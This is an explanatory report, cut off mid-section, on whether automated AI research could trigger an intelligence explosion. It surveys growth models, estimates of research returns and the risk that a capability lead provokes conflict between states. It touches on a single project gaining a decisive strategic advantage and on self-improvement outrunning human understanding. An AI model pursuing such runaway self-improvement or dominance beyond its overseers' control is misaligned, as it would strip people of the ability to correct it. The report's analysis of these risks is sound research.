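# Automated AI research, the possibility of an intelligence explosion, and the risk of conflict between states

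## The claim, its history and its terms

AI research is the work of making AI systems more capable: thinking up changes to how a system learns, writing the code, running experiments, preparing data, training the next model. Until recently people did nearly all of it. AI research automation means that AI systems do this work, and some of it has already happened. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. (The group includes academics and also staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, who know the work from inside and have a stake in it.)

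An AI system that helps build a better one may produce a successor that helps even more. If this feedback loop is strong enough, years of progress might happen within months, a possibility researchers call an intelligence explosion. A second argument, about conflict between states, depends on the first. The country or company furthest along in the loop would gain such a large advantage that its rivals might turn to sabotage, coercion or war to avoid being dominated.

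### Five linked claims

Taken apart, the argument has five steps:

1. Ability: AI systems will be able to do AI research, in the end without human labour.
2. Use: developers will hand the research over to them.
3. Acceleration: the gains will outrun diminishing returns, so progress will speed up.
4. Lead: whoever is ahead will pull away from the others.
5. Conflict: rivals will see the gap as a threat and act on it.

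Someone can accept any of these and reject the next. Ability may stall on particular kinds of work. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers finish in hours or days. Machines that can do research also won't necessarily be used for it. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that regulation or slow adoption could keep people in research jobs even after machines can match them at equal cost. They also mention politics. Local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

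Most of the technical literature is about the acceleration step, which a feedback loop does not guarantee. Engineers have long used better chips to run better chip-design software, yet chip progress never became runaway. Chan and colleagues think AI research may differ because machines could take over an ever larger share of the labour, up to all of it. They also list factors that work against acceleration: ideas get harder to find, experiments need chips, training needs data, some tasks resist automation, and some processes simply take time.

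Even rapid acceleration might barely change the leader's position if rivals copy the advances or run the same loop a few months later. The philosopher Toby Ord, however, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), expects the loop to widen the capability gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. The military value of a lead also depends on which capabilities improve. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI systems rapidly get better at improving algorithms, and perhaps at mathematics and coding, while their broader usefulness in the economy grows at an ordinary pace. A lead of that sort might give a state less military advantage than the argument requires.

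Finally, conflict depends on what governments believe and what other options they have. A rival might not notice the gap, or it might catch up, bargain, or decide that an attack is too dangerous.

Confidence in a chain of claims falls quickly as the chain grows. For illustration, if each of the five claims had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, all five together would have a chance of about 33 per cent. But conflict does not require every claim to be true. A government can attack because it *believes* a rival is about to pull away, even if acceleration would never have happened.

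### From Good to Christiano

The idea is nearly as old as computing. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines, once started, would soon outstrip human powers, according to a timeline of early arguments in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). The British mathematician Irving John Good described the mechanism, first in 1959 and then in the version usually cited, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965, though some catalogues give 1966). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

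The word is stronger than Good's premises can support. They establish that the machine could design a better one, but not how much better it would be, how long the design would take, or whether the next improvement would be harder to find than the last. Cunningham and colleagues single out this sentence because the explosion may not follow if there are diminishing returns or a bottleneck.

In late 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson debated the matter at length on the blog Overcoming Bias. Dai and Crowley summarise the debate in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson expected something like the agricultural or industrial revolution, with many people inventing many tools over decades and each tool helping with the next. Yudkowsky expected a very fast rise, possibly inside a single project. His post "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", included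 in the e-book by Yudkowsky and Hanson, discusses Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse and hoped that his tools would help people to build better tools. The tools helped a little, but human brains still did most of the work, and the tools left those brains unchanged. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky recast the dispute as a question about returns, meaning how much further cognitive ability a given investment of cognitive ability produces.

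Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that the speed at which AI rises from roughly human ability to far beyond it affects whether one project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage." Bostrom used this term for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. If the rise takes less time than the usual lag between competing projects, the first project may finish before the second has properly begun. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it together.

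The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that change would be gradual. A slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the technology itself, he reasoned, so somebody will build the worse version first, and a slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would already transform the economy and military power. He defined a "slow" takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, which is slow only compared with doubling in one. Christiano stressed that AI would affect the world sooner on his view than on the fast-takeoff view, and Yudkowsky objected to that way of putting it.

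Their disagreement matters for conflict between states. If Christiano is right, a government would watch a rival's strength grow over years, in a world that AI has already disrupted, whereas if Yudkowsky is right, it might see little before the decisive moment. In 2026, AI systems do much of the coding and people still supervise them. This fits Christiano's account of the lead-up better, but it doesn't show how fast things would move once people are no longer involved in the work.

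### What AI progress is made of

Cunningham and colleagues separate three inputs to a model's capabilities: training compute, data and algorithmic efficiency. Training compute is the computing used to train the model, and data is what the model learns from. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability developers get from a given amount of training compute. On one simple measure of this efficiency, matching GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, took about 700 times less training by 2026.

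Better algorithms require researchers to think of them and compute to test which ones work. These experiments use a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only a tenth of its 2024 research compute for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other training that never went directly into a public product.

AI systems add an unusual input, because they turn chips into labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing to match the work of 20 million researchers, within a factor of ten either way, whereas the leading companies employ thousands. Their estimate starts from the roughly ten trillion tokens a day that OpenAI could generate (tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write). They divide this by the output of models in one set of research tests, which produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up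 to eight hours, a human working day.

That comparison assumes AI systems that match top experts and need no more computing power to run than present ones. It also counts all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, most of which the company would have to take from paying customers. The 20 million extra researchers would not come with chips for experiments. If good research needs experiments in proportion to its ideas, many of these researchers would be waiting to run theirs.

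Most of the debate concerns software (algorithms, code and data) because software can complete the loop faster than chips can. A company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, but an improved chip design has to go through a factory, perhaps a new one, which can take years. Ord calls the time for one cycle of the loop the generation time, and it varies within software too. Engineers can quickly change the harness, the program that gives a model tools and instructions, but training a new model can take three months or more.

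### Three meanings of "threshold"

Writers often say that AI will cross, or has crossed, "the threshold" of self-improvement, and they mean at least three different things by it.

Some mean a level of ability, usually full automation, when AI research needs no human labour. Cunningham and colleagues use a related standard, automatability, which is met when AI systems can make technical improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost.

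Partial automation may make this distinction less clear. In a later exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano suggested measuring how well AI systems make further AI progress without human input, and predicted that this ability would improve continuously. Progress would then continue at about the same pace when machines took over from people. Yudkowsky held that change would become sudden at some higher level of ability, as it did when humans emerged from earlier hominids.

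Gradual improvements in AI can still speed up research abruptly. Suppose that research consists of many equal tasks, all necessary, and that AI does its share instantly while people do the rest. Automating half of the tasks doubles the pace. Automating 90 per cent makes research ten times as fast, and automating 99 per cent makes it a hundred times as fast, so most of the gain comes from the last few tasks. Real research is messier, but the pattern explains how a forecast of continuous progress can still be alarming. According to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Tom Davidson, who studies AI take-off, forecast in 2023 that AI would go from a fifth of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and that significantly superhuman systems would follow within another year.

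Economists who model the loop usually think in terms of the strength of its feedback, meaning the percentage by which a 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency raises the rate of further improvement, with human labour and chips held fixed. Progress accelerates by itself when this figure is above 1. That could happen before full automation if partly automated research feeds back strongly enough, but it might never happen if ideas get harder to find faster than the automated workforce grows. Feedback can also rise above 1 for a while and fall again once AI has used up the improvements it is good at finding, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. By their rough calculation, feedback is still below 1 but rising.

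Companies and governments use the word for a line in their rules that marks where they want precautions to begin, and they can move that line. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, OpenAI's 2023 safety framework warned of a system that improves its own ability to improve itself, in a burst that people might be unable to anticipate. A model may cross such a line while feedback is far below 1, and feedback could also reach 1 before any model crosses the line.

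### Two definitions of an explosion

Two groups that published within weeks of each other, and cite each other's work, define "intelligence explosion" differently. Chan and colleagues use it to mean a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. If progress became ten times faster for a year and then levelled off, it would be an intelligence explosion under the first definition but not the second.

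Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. The equations describe a period of very fast growth and stop applying before that growth becomes infinite. The compression of progress into a short time is what matters for questions about governments and war, so from here on this report uses "intelligence explosion" in Chan and colleagues' sense.

Cunningham and colleagues concentrate on self-sustaining acceleration, which is weaker than what they call an "explosion". Chan and colleagues regard it as necessary for an explosion that comes from software alone. That seems right for a lasting explosion, but a sudden jump in the number of automated researchers might compress a few years of progress into months and then fade, without the feedback ever exceeding 1. A rival government might not care about the difference between such a burst and a lasting explosion.

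"Recursive self-improvement" is used even more loosely. Ord applies it even where humans do almost all the work or the gains soon fade, while Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve it for full automation. The wider use is safer because it doesn't assume full automation or lasting gains.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AI research automation | AI systems doing the work of AI research and engineering; "full" when it needs no human labour |
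| Recursive self-improvement | AI systems contributing to better AI systems, which contribute more in turn; implies neither full automation nor acceleration |
| Intelligence explosion | An AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less |
| Software-driven intelligence explosion | An intelligence explosion from better algorithms, data and code alone, on a roughly fixed stock of chips |
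| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs |
| Algorithmic efficiency (*A*) | The inverse of the computing needed to reach a given level of capability |
| Experimental compute | Computing for testing research ideas, as distinct from final training runs and from running AI researchers |
| Generation time | The time from one AI system to the improved system that replaces it in research |
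| Uplift | The factor by which AI use raises a person's or a laboratory's research output |
| Capability gap | The difference in usable AI capability between two rivals at one moment; a lead, by contrast, is a length of time |
| Preventive attack | An attack meant to stop a rival's future rise; a pre-emptive attack hits a rival that is about to strike |

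## When growth models predict acceleration

Once AI systems do AI research, each improvement they find has two effects. It lets them do more research on the same chips, because they are the programs being made more efficient. It also uses up an idea, and the next one will probably be harder to find. Growth models compare the strength of these effects to calculate whether progress would accelerate.

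### From Jones's equation to *r* above 1

Most of the models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how an economy's stock of ideas grows. Written for AI, with ^ marking an exponent, it is:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

*A* is algorithmic efficiency and dA/dt is how fast it rises. *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for the productivity of one researcher. Whether the model predicts acceleration depends on the two exponents.

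Lambda (λ) stands for the returns to research labour. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the amount of progress they make. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers produces only about 1.4 times as much progress, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work and are hard to coordinate. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect.

Beta (β) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by *A* shows that the percentage growth rate of efficiency is proportional to L^λ / A^β. If β is 1 and the staff stays the same, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate. A field that relies on people therefore has to keep hiring to maintain its pace, and a human workforce grows slowly. Chan and colleagues point out that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. A fully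 automated workforce could grow that much in months or years at the present pace of efficiency gains.

To put AI into the equation, suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If a new algorithm halves the computing that each automated researcher needs, the same chips run twice as many of them. Labour is then proportional to *A*, so kA (with k a constant) can take the place of *L*:

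dA/dt = c × A^(1 + λ − β)

Here c combines the other constants. Dividing by *A* once more gives a growth rate of c × A^(λ − β), which rises with *A* when λ is larger than β, so progress accelerates even without more people or chips. If λ is smaller than β, progress slows down, and if they are equal, it continues at a steady percentage rate. Researchers usually compare the two using the ratio *r* = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1.

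From here on, *r* means the ratio λ/β, although Ord uses the same letter for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Both quantities are above 1 when λ is greater than β, but their values differ. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.3, the ratio is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.3.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) shows the same balance without algebra, using a toy example. One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the chips can run two researchers. Suppose each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, then four researchers need four and a half months to write eighteen, so progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers, the doublings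 shorten from 2 months to 1.5 months, then 1.1 months, and so on. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, and the tipping point lies between them, where each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last.

The step from efficiency to labour is less solid than the algebra around it. It works well if *A* measures how efficiently AI systems run, since greater efficiency lets the same computing power run more researchers. But existing estimates of *r* for AI use the computing needed to *train* a system, and gains there produce better researchers, not more of them. Chan and colleagues concede that it may be wrong to count a doubling of training efficiency as a doubling of staff. It could be worth more, because many mediocre researchers may never replace one genius. Ord makes the related point that an equation about efficiency describes a "labour explosion" and leaves intelligence out.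 He treats the result as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that was more effective.

### From today's pace to ten times as fast

The number of AI researchers the chips can run sets the loop's starting pace, and *r* determines whether the pace then rises or falls. Chan and colleagues' figure of 20 million for OpenAI has a wide margin because they put a researcher's working day at anywhere between 50,000 and 5 million tokens. The figure also assumes that running each AI researcher takes as much computation as running today's systems. Forethought suggests that the first systems able to do all the work may need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million of them would then do the work of only a few thousand people, and the speed-up would begin modestly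 and grow as the systems came to need less computation.

Chan and colleagues give an example with no initial jump. They set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, averages of estimates that Ho and Whitfill (2025) drew from past progress in three subfields of AI. They start from a recent estimate that software improvements double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before: 4.5 months, then 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 and so on. The growth rate has risen tenfold after about eight and a half doublings. They round this up to nine doublings, which take about 17 months in total. At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

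Most of the acceleration comes late. In the first year, the example yields less than 18 months of software progress at today's pace, so a government looking at that year's figures would see only a modest speedup.

The value of λ looks suspicious. At 1.40, doubling the workforce multiplies the pace of research by about 2.6, which implies that each researcher becomes more productive as the workforce grows. The stepping-on-toes effect requires λ to be at most 1. The speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio, *r*. If *r* stays at 1.39 but λ is 1, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. If λ is 0.5, it takes about 44. Someone who knew only *r* could therefore tell whether progress would accelerate, but not whether the rest of the world would have one year or nearly four to respond.

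### Adding up the feedback loops

Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition, which covers research shared by people and AI systems as well as research done by AI systems alone. They draw AI progress as a diagram of arrows between quantities. Each arrow has a strength, which is the percentage change in the quantity at its head that follows from a 1 per cent change in the quantity at its tail. The strength of a loop is the product of the strengths of its arrows. They add up the strengths of all the loops that lead from algorithmic efficiency back to the rate of new improvements, and acceleration sustains itself if the total is above 1.

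Their basic model has two loops. In the first, existing algorithms directly help or hinder the search for new ones. In the second, they make AI systems more capable, which speeds up the search. To use invented numbers, suppose the direct loop has a strength of 0.2, 1 per cent more efficiency makes AI systems 0.5 per cent more capable, and 1 per cent more capability speeds up research by 1.2 per cent. The capability loop then has a strength of 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, so the total is 0.8 and any acceleration fades. If better tools and habits raised the 1.2 to 1.8, the total would be 1.1 and acceleration would sustain itself, even with people still doing much of the work. Under full automation, the total is Ord's exponent, 1 + λ − β.

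These strengths won't stay constant. If AI agents run experiments ever faster but people still have to judge the results, each gain in capability helps less than the last. A shortage of good data or of chips for experiments can weaken the loop in the same way.

Growth spurts arise when AI helps more with some parts of model development than with others, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely. Suppose that training a model has two stages that cost the same and that AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45 per cent, and making it a hundred times cheaper cuts it by 49.5 per cent. The total cost can never fall by more than half, so the spurt stalls until AI learns to improve the other stage too. Some improvements also have low limits. If the programs that carry out a model's arithmetic run at half of their possible efficiency,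 they can only become twice as efficient. AI should help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making models cheaper to run, and less where checking takes many, as with new architectures.

Unevenness can also produce the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe. In their model, whether algorithmic progress accelerates depends only on the capabilities that help to improve algorithms. Broader capabilities accelerate too only if better algorithms keep improving them, and that effect may weaken. AI systems might surpass people at tasks with a clear score, such as optimising code, but still lack the data to become good at messier work. In practice, narrow and broad progress would be harder to separate than they are in the model. A narrow system trained to raise benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples, and progress would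 then quickly become broad.

### A reproduction number for AI

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by the average number of people each patient infects. If the number is above 1 the disease spreads, and below 1 it dies out. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar reproduction number for gains in AI research ability:

R = χ × a / σ

Here *a* is how strongly better AI could raise the productivity of later research. Chi (χ) is the share of that potential that survives testing, review, training and deployment to reach the next system. Sigma (σ) is how quickly research gets harder as it advances. If R is above 1, a small gain now leads to a larger gain in the next development cycle. In the fully automated version of Jones's equation, χ is 1, *a* corresponds to λ and σ to β, so R equals *r*.

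Adding χ is useful because whether a laboratory crosses the threshold then depends on its organisation as well as its AI model. R could stay below 1 at a laboratory with brilliant AI researchers if their results pile up awaiting review, and could be above 1 at one with weaker AI if it uses every good result. Burtsev stresses that the crossing need not happen at any particular level of capability. In his simplest model, more chips or staff make research faster without changing R. The speed of progress is therefore poor evidence of whether R has passed 1.

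In one of Burtsev's scenarios, *a* is 3, σ starts at 2 and χ starts at 0.5, which gives an initial R of 0.75. As the laboratory gets better at using what its AI systems produce, R rises slightly above 1. But research keeps getting harder, and R falls below 1 again well before AI reaches general human ability. The brief period above 1 still brings that date forward, from 24 years away to about 13. Burtsev chose these inputs to show how the mechanism behaves, and neither date is a forecast. The scenario shows that crossing the threshold need not be dramatic or permanent.

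### Why the length of the loop matters

If each doubling in the 17-month example takes 76 per cent as long as the last, infinitely many doublings fit into about 19 months. On a graph, *A* rises towards a vertical line that it never crosses, called a vertical asymptote. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a similar pattern in 1985, in a model that Ord retells. Suppose that AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. Running on the faster machines, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, so computing speed becomes infinite by the end of the fourth year.

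Ord asks what produces the infinity, and finds that growth whose percentage rate keeps rising has been conflated with growth that approaches a vertical asymptote. The two always occur together in equations like Jones's, where the rate of improvement depends on a power of *A*, but this is a peculiarity of the formula. If the rate of improvement is instead proportional to *A* multiplied by its own logarithm, *A* eventually outgrows every exponential but is finite at every date.

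His more important result comes from treating the loop as a series of separate steps. Jones's equation assumes that every improvement is put to use immediately. In practice, a laboratory has to finish a system before it can use it, which takes one generation time. Any finite number of rounds adds only a finite amount of capability, so reaching an asymptote requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time. That can happen only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for the total time to stay finite. Rounds of one year, then a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on never add up to more than two years. Rounds of one year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so there is no asymptote.

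The size of each improvement has little effect on whether capability reaches a vertical asymptote. Adding the same small amount each round produces one if every round takes half as long as the last, while yearly rounds never do, even if the first multiplies capability a thousandfold and each later round multiplies it by more.

The smooth curve assumes that each improvement speeds up research immediately, but a new model can't help with research until it has been trained. Chan and colleagues report that a training run takes three months or more. In the 17-month example, the third doubling of efficiency takes 2.6 months and the ninth takes about two weeks. Efficiency rises sixteenfold in the last little over three months. If every improvement required a three-month run, one new model would have to deliver that whole gain, and the far smaller workforce that existed before the run began would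 have to design it.

Developers can get around this by improving a model after its main training or giving it better tools. More efficient algorithms also shorten training, but a laboratory can use a doubling of efficiency either to train the same model in half the time or to train a better model in the same time, not both. Forethought thinks acceleration could continue if training runs and experiments become progressively shorter. Ord is more doubtful. The fastest loops, such as an AI agent rewriting its own tools, take seconds but affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research, and he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

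Ord therefore finds it plausible that AI help first speeds up growth by shortening the generation time, until the generation time reaches a floor. Growth would then continue at a fast but constant percentage rate until *A* approaches some ceiling. This would still be an intelligence explosion in the sense that matters for governments. If automation made AI research ten times as fast and the pace never rose again, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the old pace. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, which would show how near the floor they are. He argues that measuring the strength of feedback over one stretch cannot show whether growth is heading for an asymptote, because that depends on how the loop behaves at levels of capability that nobody has reached.

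### How fast and how far

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) simulates AI progress from the moment a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. It assumes that the company's stock of chips stays fixed from then on and that nobody pauses the work to check for safety or legal risk. The results depend mainly on three inputs: the starting pace of progress, its acceleration and its ceiling.

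| Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times the 2020–2024 pace, median 8 | Surveys of AI researchers, a list of likely gains, a simple model of research |
| Returns to research effort, *r* | 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2 | Past progress, adjusted for limited experimental compute and for AI becoming smarter |
| Room for improvement below the ceiling | 6 to 16 factors of ten in efficiency | A comparison with how efficiently humans learn, plus guesses about gains beyond that |

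Davidson and Houlden run a simulation many times with values drawn at random from these ranges, starting from AI systems that already match the company's own researchers. They find about a 60 per cent chance that the process compresses at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 40 per cent chance that it compresses them into four months. For ten years of progress, the figures are about 20 per cent and 10 per cent. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT. These timescales are much longer than the days or weeks that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* treated as plausible for such a leap, but the probabilities are far higher than a sceptic would accept.

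"Progress" here means progress from all sources at recent rates. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that to better software and half to more computing, so with chips fixed, three years of progress requires six years' worth of software improvement. In the median run, software starts out improving at eight times its recent pace. A year at that pace would be enough without any acceleration, even if the pace fell slightly. The 60 per cent figure therefore reflects the initial speed-up at least as much as recursive feedback.

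They also put the probability that progress accelerates after the initial jump at about 60 per cent, which follows almost directly from the range they chose for *r*. They draw *r* uniformly on a logarithmic scale, and on that scale about 58 per cent of the range from 0.4 to 3.6 lies above 1. Lowering the bottom of the range to 0.2 would reduce the figure to about 44 per cent.

The ceiling matters most for the extreme outcomes. The simulation lowers *r* by a fixed amount with each doubling of software, so that *r* is zero when software reaches the ceiling. Computing and algorithms together have recently multiplied the effective computing behind AI by about ten a year, so a ceiling 6 to 16 factors of ten away leaves room for 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate. Fitting ten years of progress into one requires a high ceiling and an *r* that stays favourable until software gets close to it.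 Davidson and Houlden conclude that progress averaged over a year could easily be three times as fast as now and might be ten times as fast, but won't be thirty times as fast without a radically new kind of AI. The last conclusion follows mostly from the assumed ceiling, since no run has thirty years of progress available. They call the ceiling a massive remaining uncertainty and the whole model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

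The broad conclusion holds in two variants of the model, one that uses some of the software gains to shorten training runs and one with a gradual build-up to full automation. This is reassuring about the model's structure, but both variants rely on the same guesses about its inputs.

### Software and hardware together

Holding chips fixed isolates the fastest loop, but a company whose AI is improving rapidly would also buy more chips, and AI would help to design them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) models several kinds of research that feed one another. Cunningham and colleagues explain the result with a matrix, a square table of numbers giving the strength of each link. Acceleration sustains itself if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, a single number for the strength of the whole network, is above 1.

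Links between software and hardware research can produce an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. Suppose each has a feedback strength of 0.8 on itself and 0.3 on the other. Each alone is below the threshold of 1, but when both advance together the dominant eigenvalue is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. According to Chan and colleagues, the paper shows that fast enough automation of both kinds of research could in principle produce an explosion even if some tasks remain unautomated. "Explosion" here has the strict mathematical meaning that research labour and economic output go to infinity in finite time.

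Revenue can also create a feedback loop, in which better AI earns money that pays for more chips and data, which make AI better again. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this already happens inside individual companies, and that a strong enough loop could sustain an acceleration even if algorithms did not improve.

These wider loops make acceleration more likely, but it may not be quick. Ord thinks that developing a successor to the lithography used for today's most advanced chips would take decades. An eigenvalue above 1 leads to acceleration but does not determine whether it lasts months or a generation.

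Burtsev applies the same mathematics to a network of laboratories. The network's reproduction number can exceed 1 even when each laboratory's is below 1, if improvements pass easily between them. In his illustrative runs, an open network of individually weaker laboratories takes about 2.8 years to get from general human ability to far beyond it. Closed laboratories that share little take 6.1 years, despite putting in more effort. If this is right, a regulator who checked each company separately could find each one below the threshold and miss the acceleration.

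### What the equations leave out

Economists have tested equations of this kind on industries that grow by a few per cent a year. An intelligence explosion would involve growth many times faster, with a research workforce larger than any in history. The equations imply that infinite labour would produce infinite progress in finite time. Chan and colleagues regard this as plainly wrong, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can run only so fast. Nobody knows how large the workforce can get before the error becomes serious. Twenty million researchers might already be too many for a fixed λ to describe if most of the important work has to be done in sequence.

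The models also include little detail about how the improvements come about. Davidson and Houlden extrapolate the effort needed to double efficiency without specifying whether AI systems would design new algorithms, generate better training data or do something else. Progress could be faster than in any of their runs if a discovery opened up a new approach, or it could stop soon after full automation if an approach were exhausted. Their smooth curves understate both possibilities. The curves also hide a dependence on chips. Some algorithms help only at larger scales of training, so part of what looks like software progress might not continue on a fixed stock of chips.

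The models also leave out people's decisions. A company might slow down because it no longer understands its own systems, or a government might order it to. Forethought compares this to the pandemic, when countries imposed restrictions as infections rose and lifted them as infections fell. If AI progress began to run away, people might become alarmed and add barriers, then grow impatient and remove them if progress slowed. A society that kept adjusting its restrictions this way could end up with steady exponential growth, even though the equations require *r* to be exactly 1 for that, which looks like an unlikely coincidence.

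## Statistical estimates from past AI progress

Researchers estimate *r*, the returns to research effort, from how much effort past improvements in AI took, and they assume that automated researchers would get similar returns. The growth equations don't determine *r*, and nobody can measure it in a fully automated laboratory because none exists yet.

### Doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort

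There is good evidence from outside AI that ideas get harder to find. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020), industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research to keep progress steady. AI research also uses up its easy gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) mentions two that laboratories could make only once: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

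In Jones's equation, efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate only if research effort grows just fast enough to offset this rising difficulty. If past progress was steady, researchers can therefore estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. The result is the number of times efficiency doubled for each doubling of effort. For example, if efficiency triples every year while effort doubles, *r* is about 1.58, because a tripling is about 1.58 doublings. If effort also tripled, *r* would be 1.

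In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort in three subfields of AI. Their central estimates of *r* range from about 1.2 to 1.9. For language models the estimate is 1.89, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision it is 1.26, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09, which includes values below 1, at which progress would fizzle out. The interval for reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, also includes values below 1.

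Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of progress for each subfield, which is too little data to separate λ from β. This helps explain the implausible λ of 1.40 in Chan and colleagues' 17-month example. Ho and Whitfill hope that the ratio of the two is more reliable than either value alone. Computer chess has much better data, because chess programs have ratings that go back many years. Tadepalli's list of published estimates gives *r* for chess as 0.83, with a range of 0.53 to 1.12, from work by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024). So the field with the best data has the lowest central estimate on the list, although chess programs are very different from language models.

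Papers are also a poor measure of the work that goes into a commercial model, so Ho and Whitfill tried a second method, measuring research effort by a mix of staff and computing at OpenAI since late 2022. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on computing about 3.7-fold. Ho and Whitfill give computing two thirds of the weight, partly because OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries. On these figures, effort grew about 3.2-fold a year while efficiency tripled, so *r* is about 0.96. The other measure of effort gives an *r* of almost 2 for the same kind of AI.

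### Which way the errors push

The figure for efficiency is at least as uncertain as the figure for effort. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay by Ho, collects estimates of how fast developers have cut the computing needed to train a model of given ability. With their error bars, these range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The rate is hard to measure because companies often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks become too easy to track long trends. Ho's best guess, counting all stages of training, is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. If research effort triples each year, tenfold progress implies an *r* of 2.1, but the ends of his interval imply 0.6 and 3.6, a range wide enough to change whether the model predicts an explosion.

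Some of the known errors at least have a direction.

| Source of error | Effect on the estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Counting only company research, although academic research also contributes and probably grows more slowly | Too low |
| Leaving out improvements made after a model's main training run | Too low |
| Assuming steady progress over a period when progress was speeding up | Too low |
| Using benchmark scores that rise faster than real usefulness | Too high |
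| Leaving out fast-growing spending on training data | Too high |
| Crediting algorithms with gains that also needed larger training runs | Too high for a fixed stock of chips |
| Assuming that all laboratories have equally good software at any moment | Could be either |
| Counting researchers without allowing for their intelligence | Could be either |

Ho doubts that better algorithms alone explain such rapid progress, and he thinks better data accounts for much of it. Leading companies now spend billions of dollars on data, which neither of the two measures of effort includes. One way to improve data is distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's ability with 3 per cent of the computing. Such a saving depends on first training the larger model, even though it looks like pure software progress.

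### Algorithms that need larger computers

The most serious confound is that chips and algorithms improved together. Researchers usually credit algorithms with any gain in capability that growth in training compute cannot explain. This works if a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in training runs of every size.

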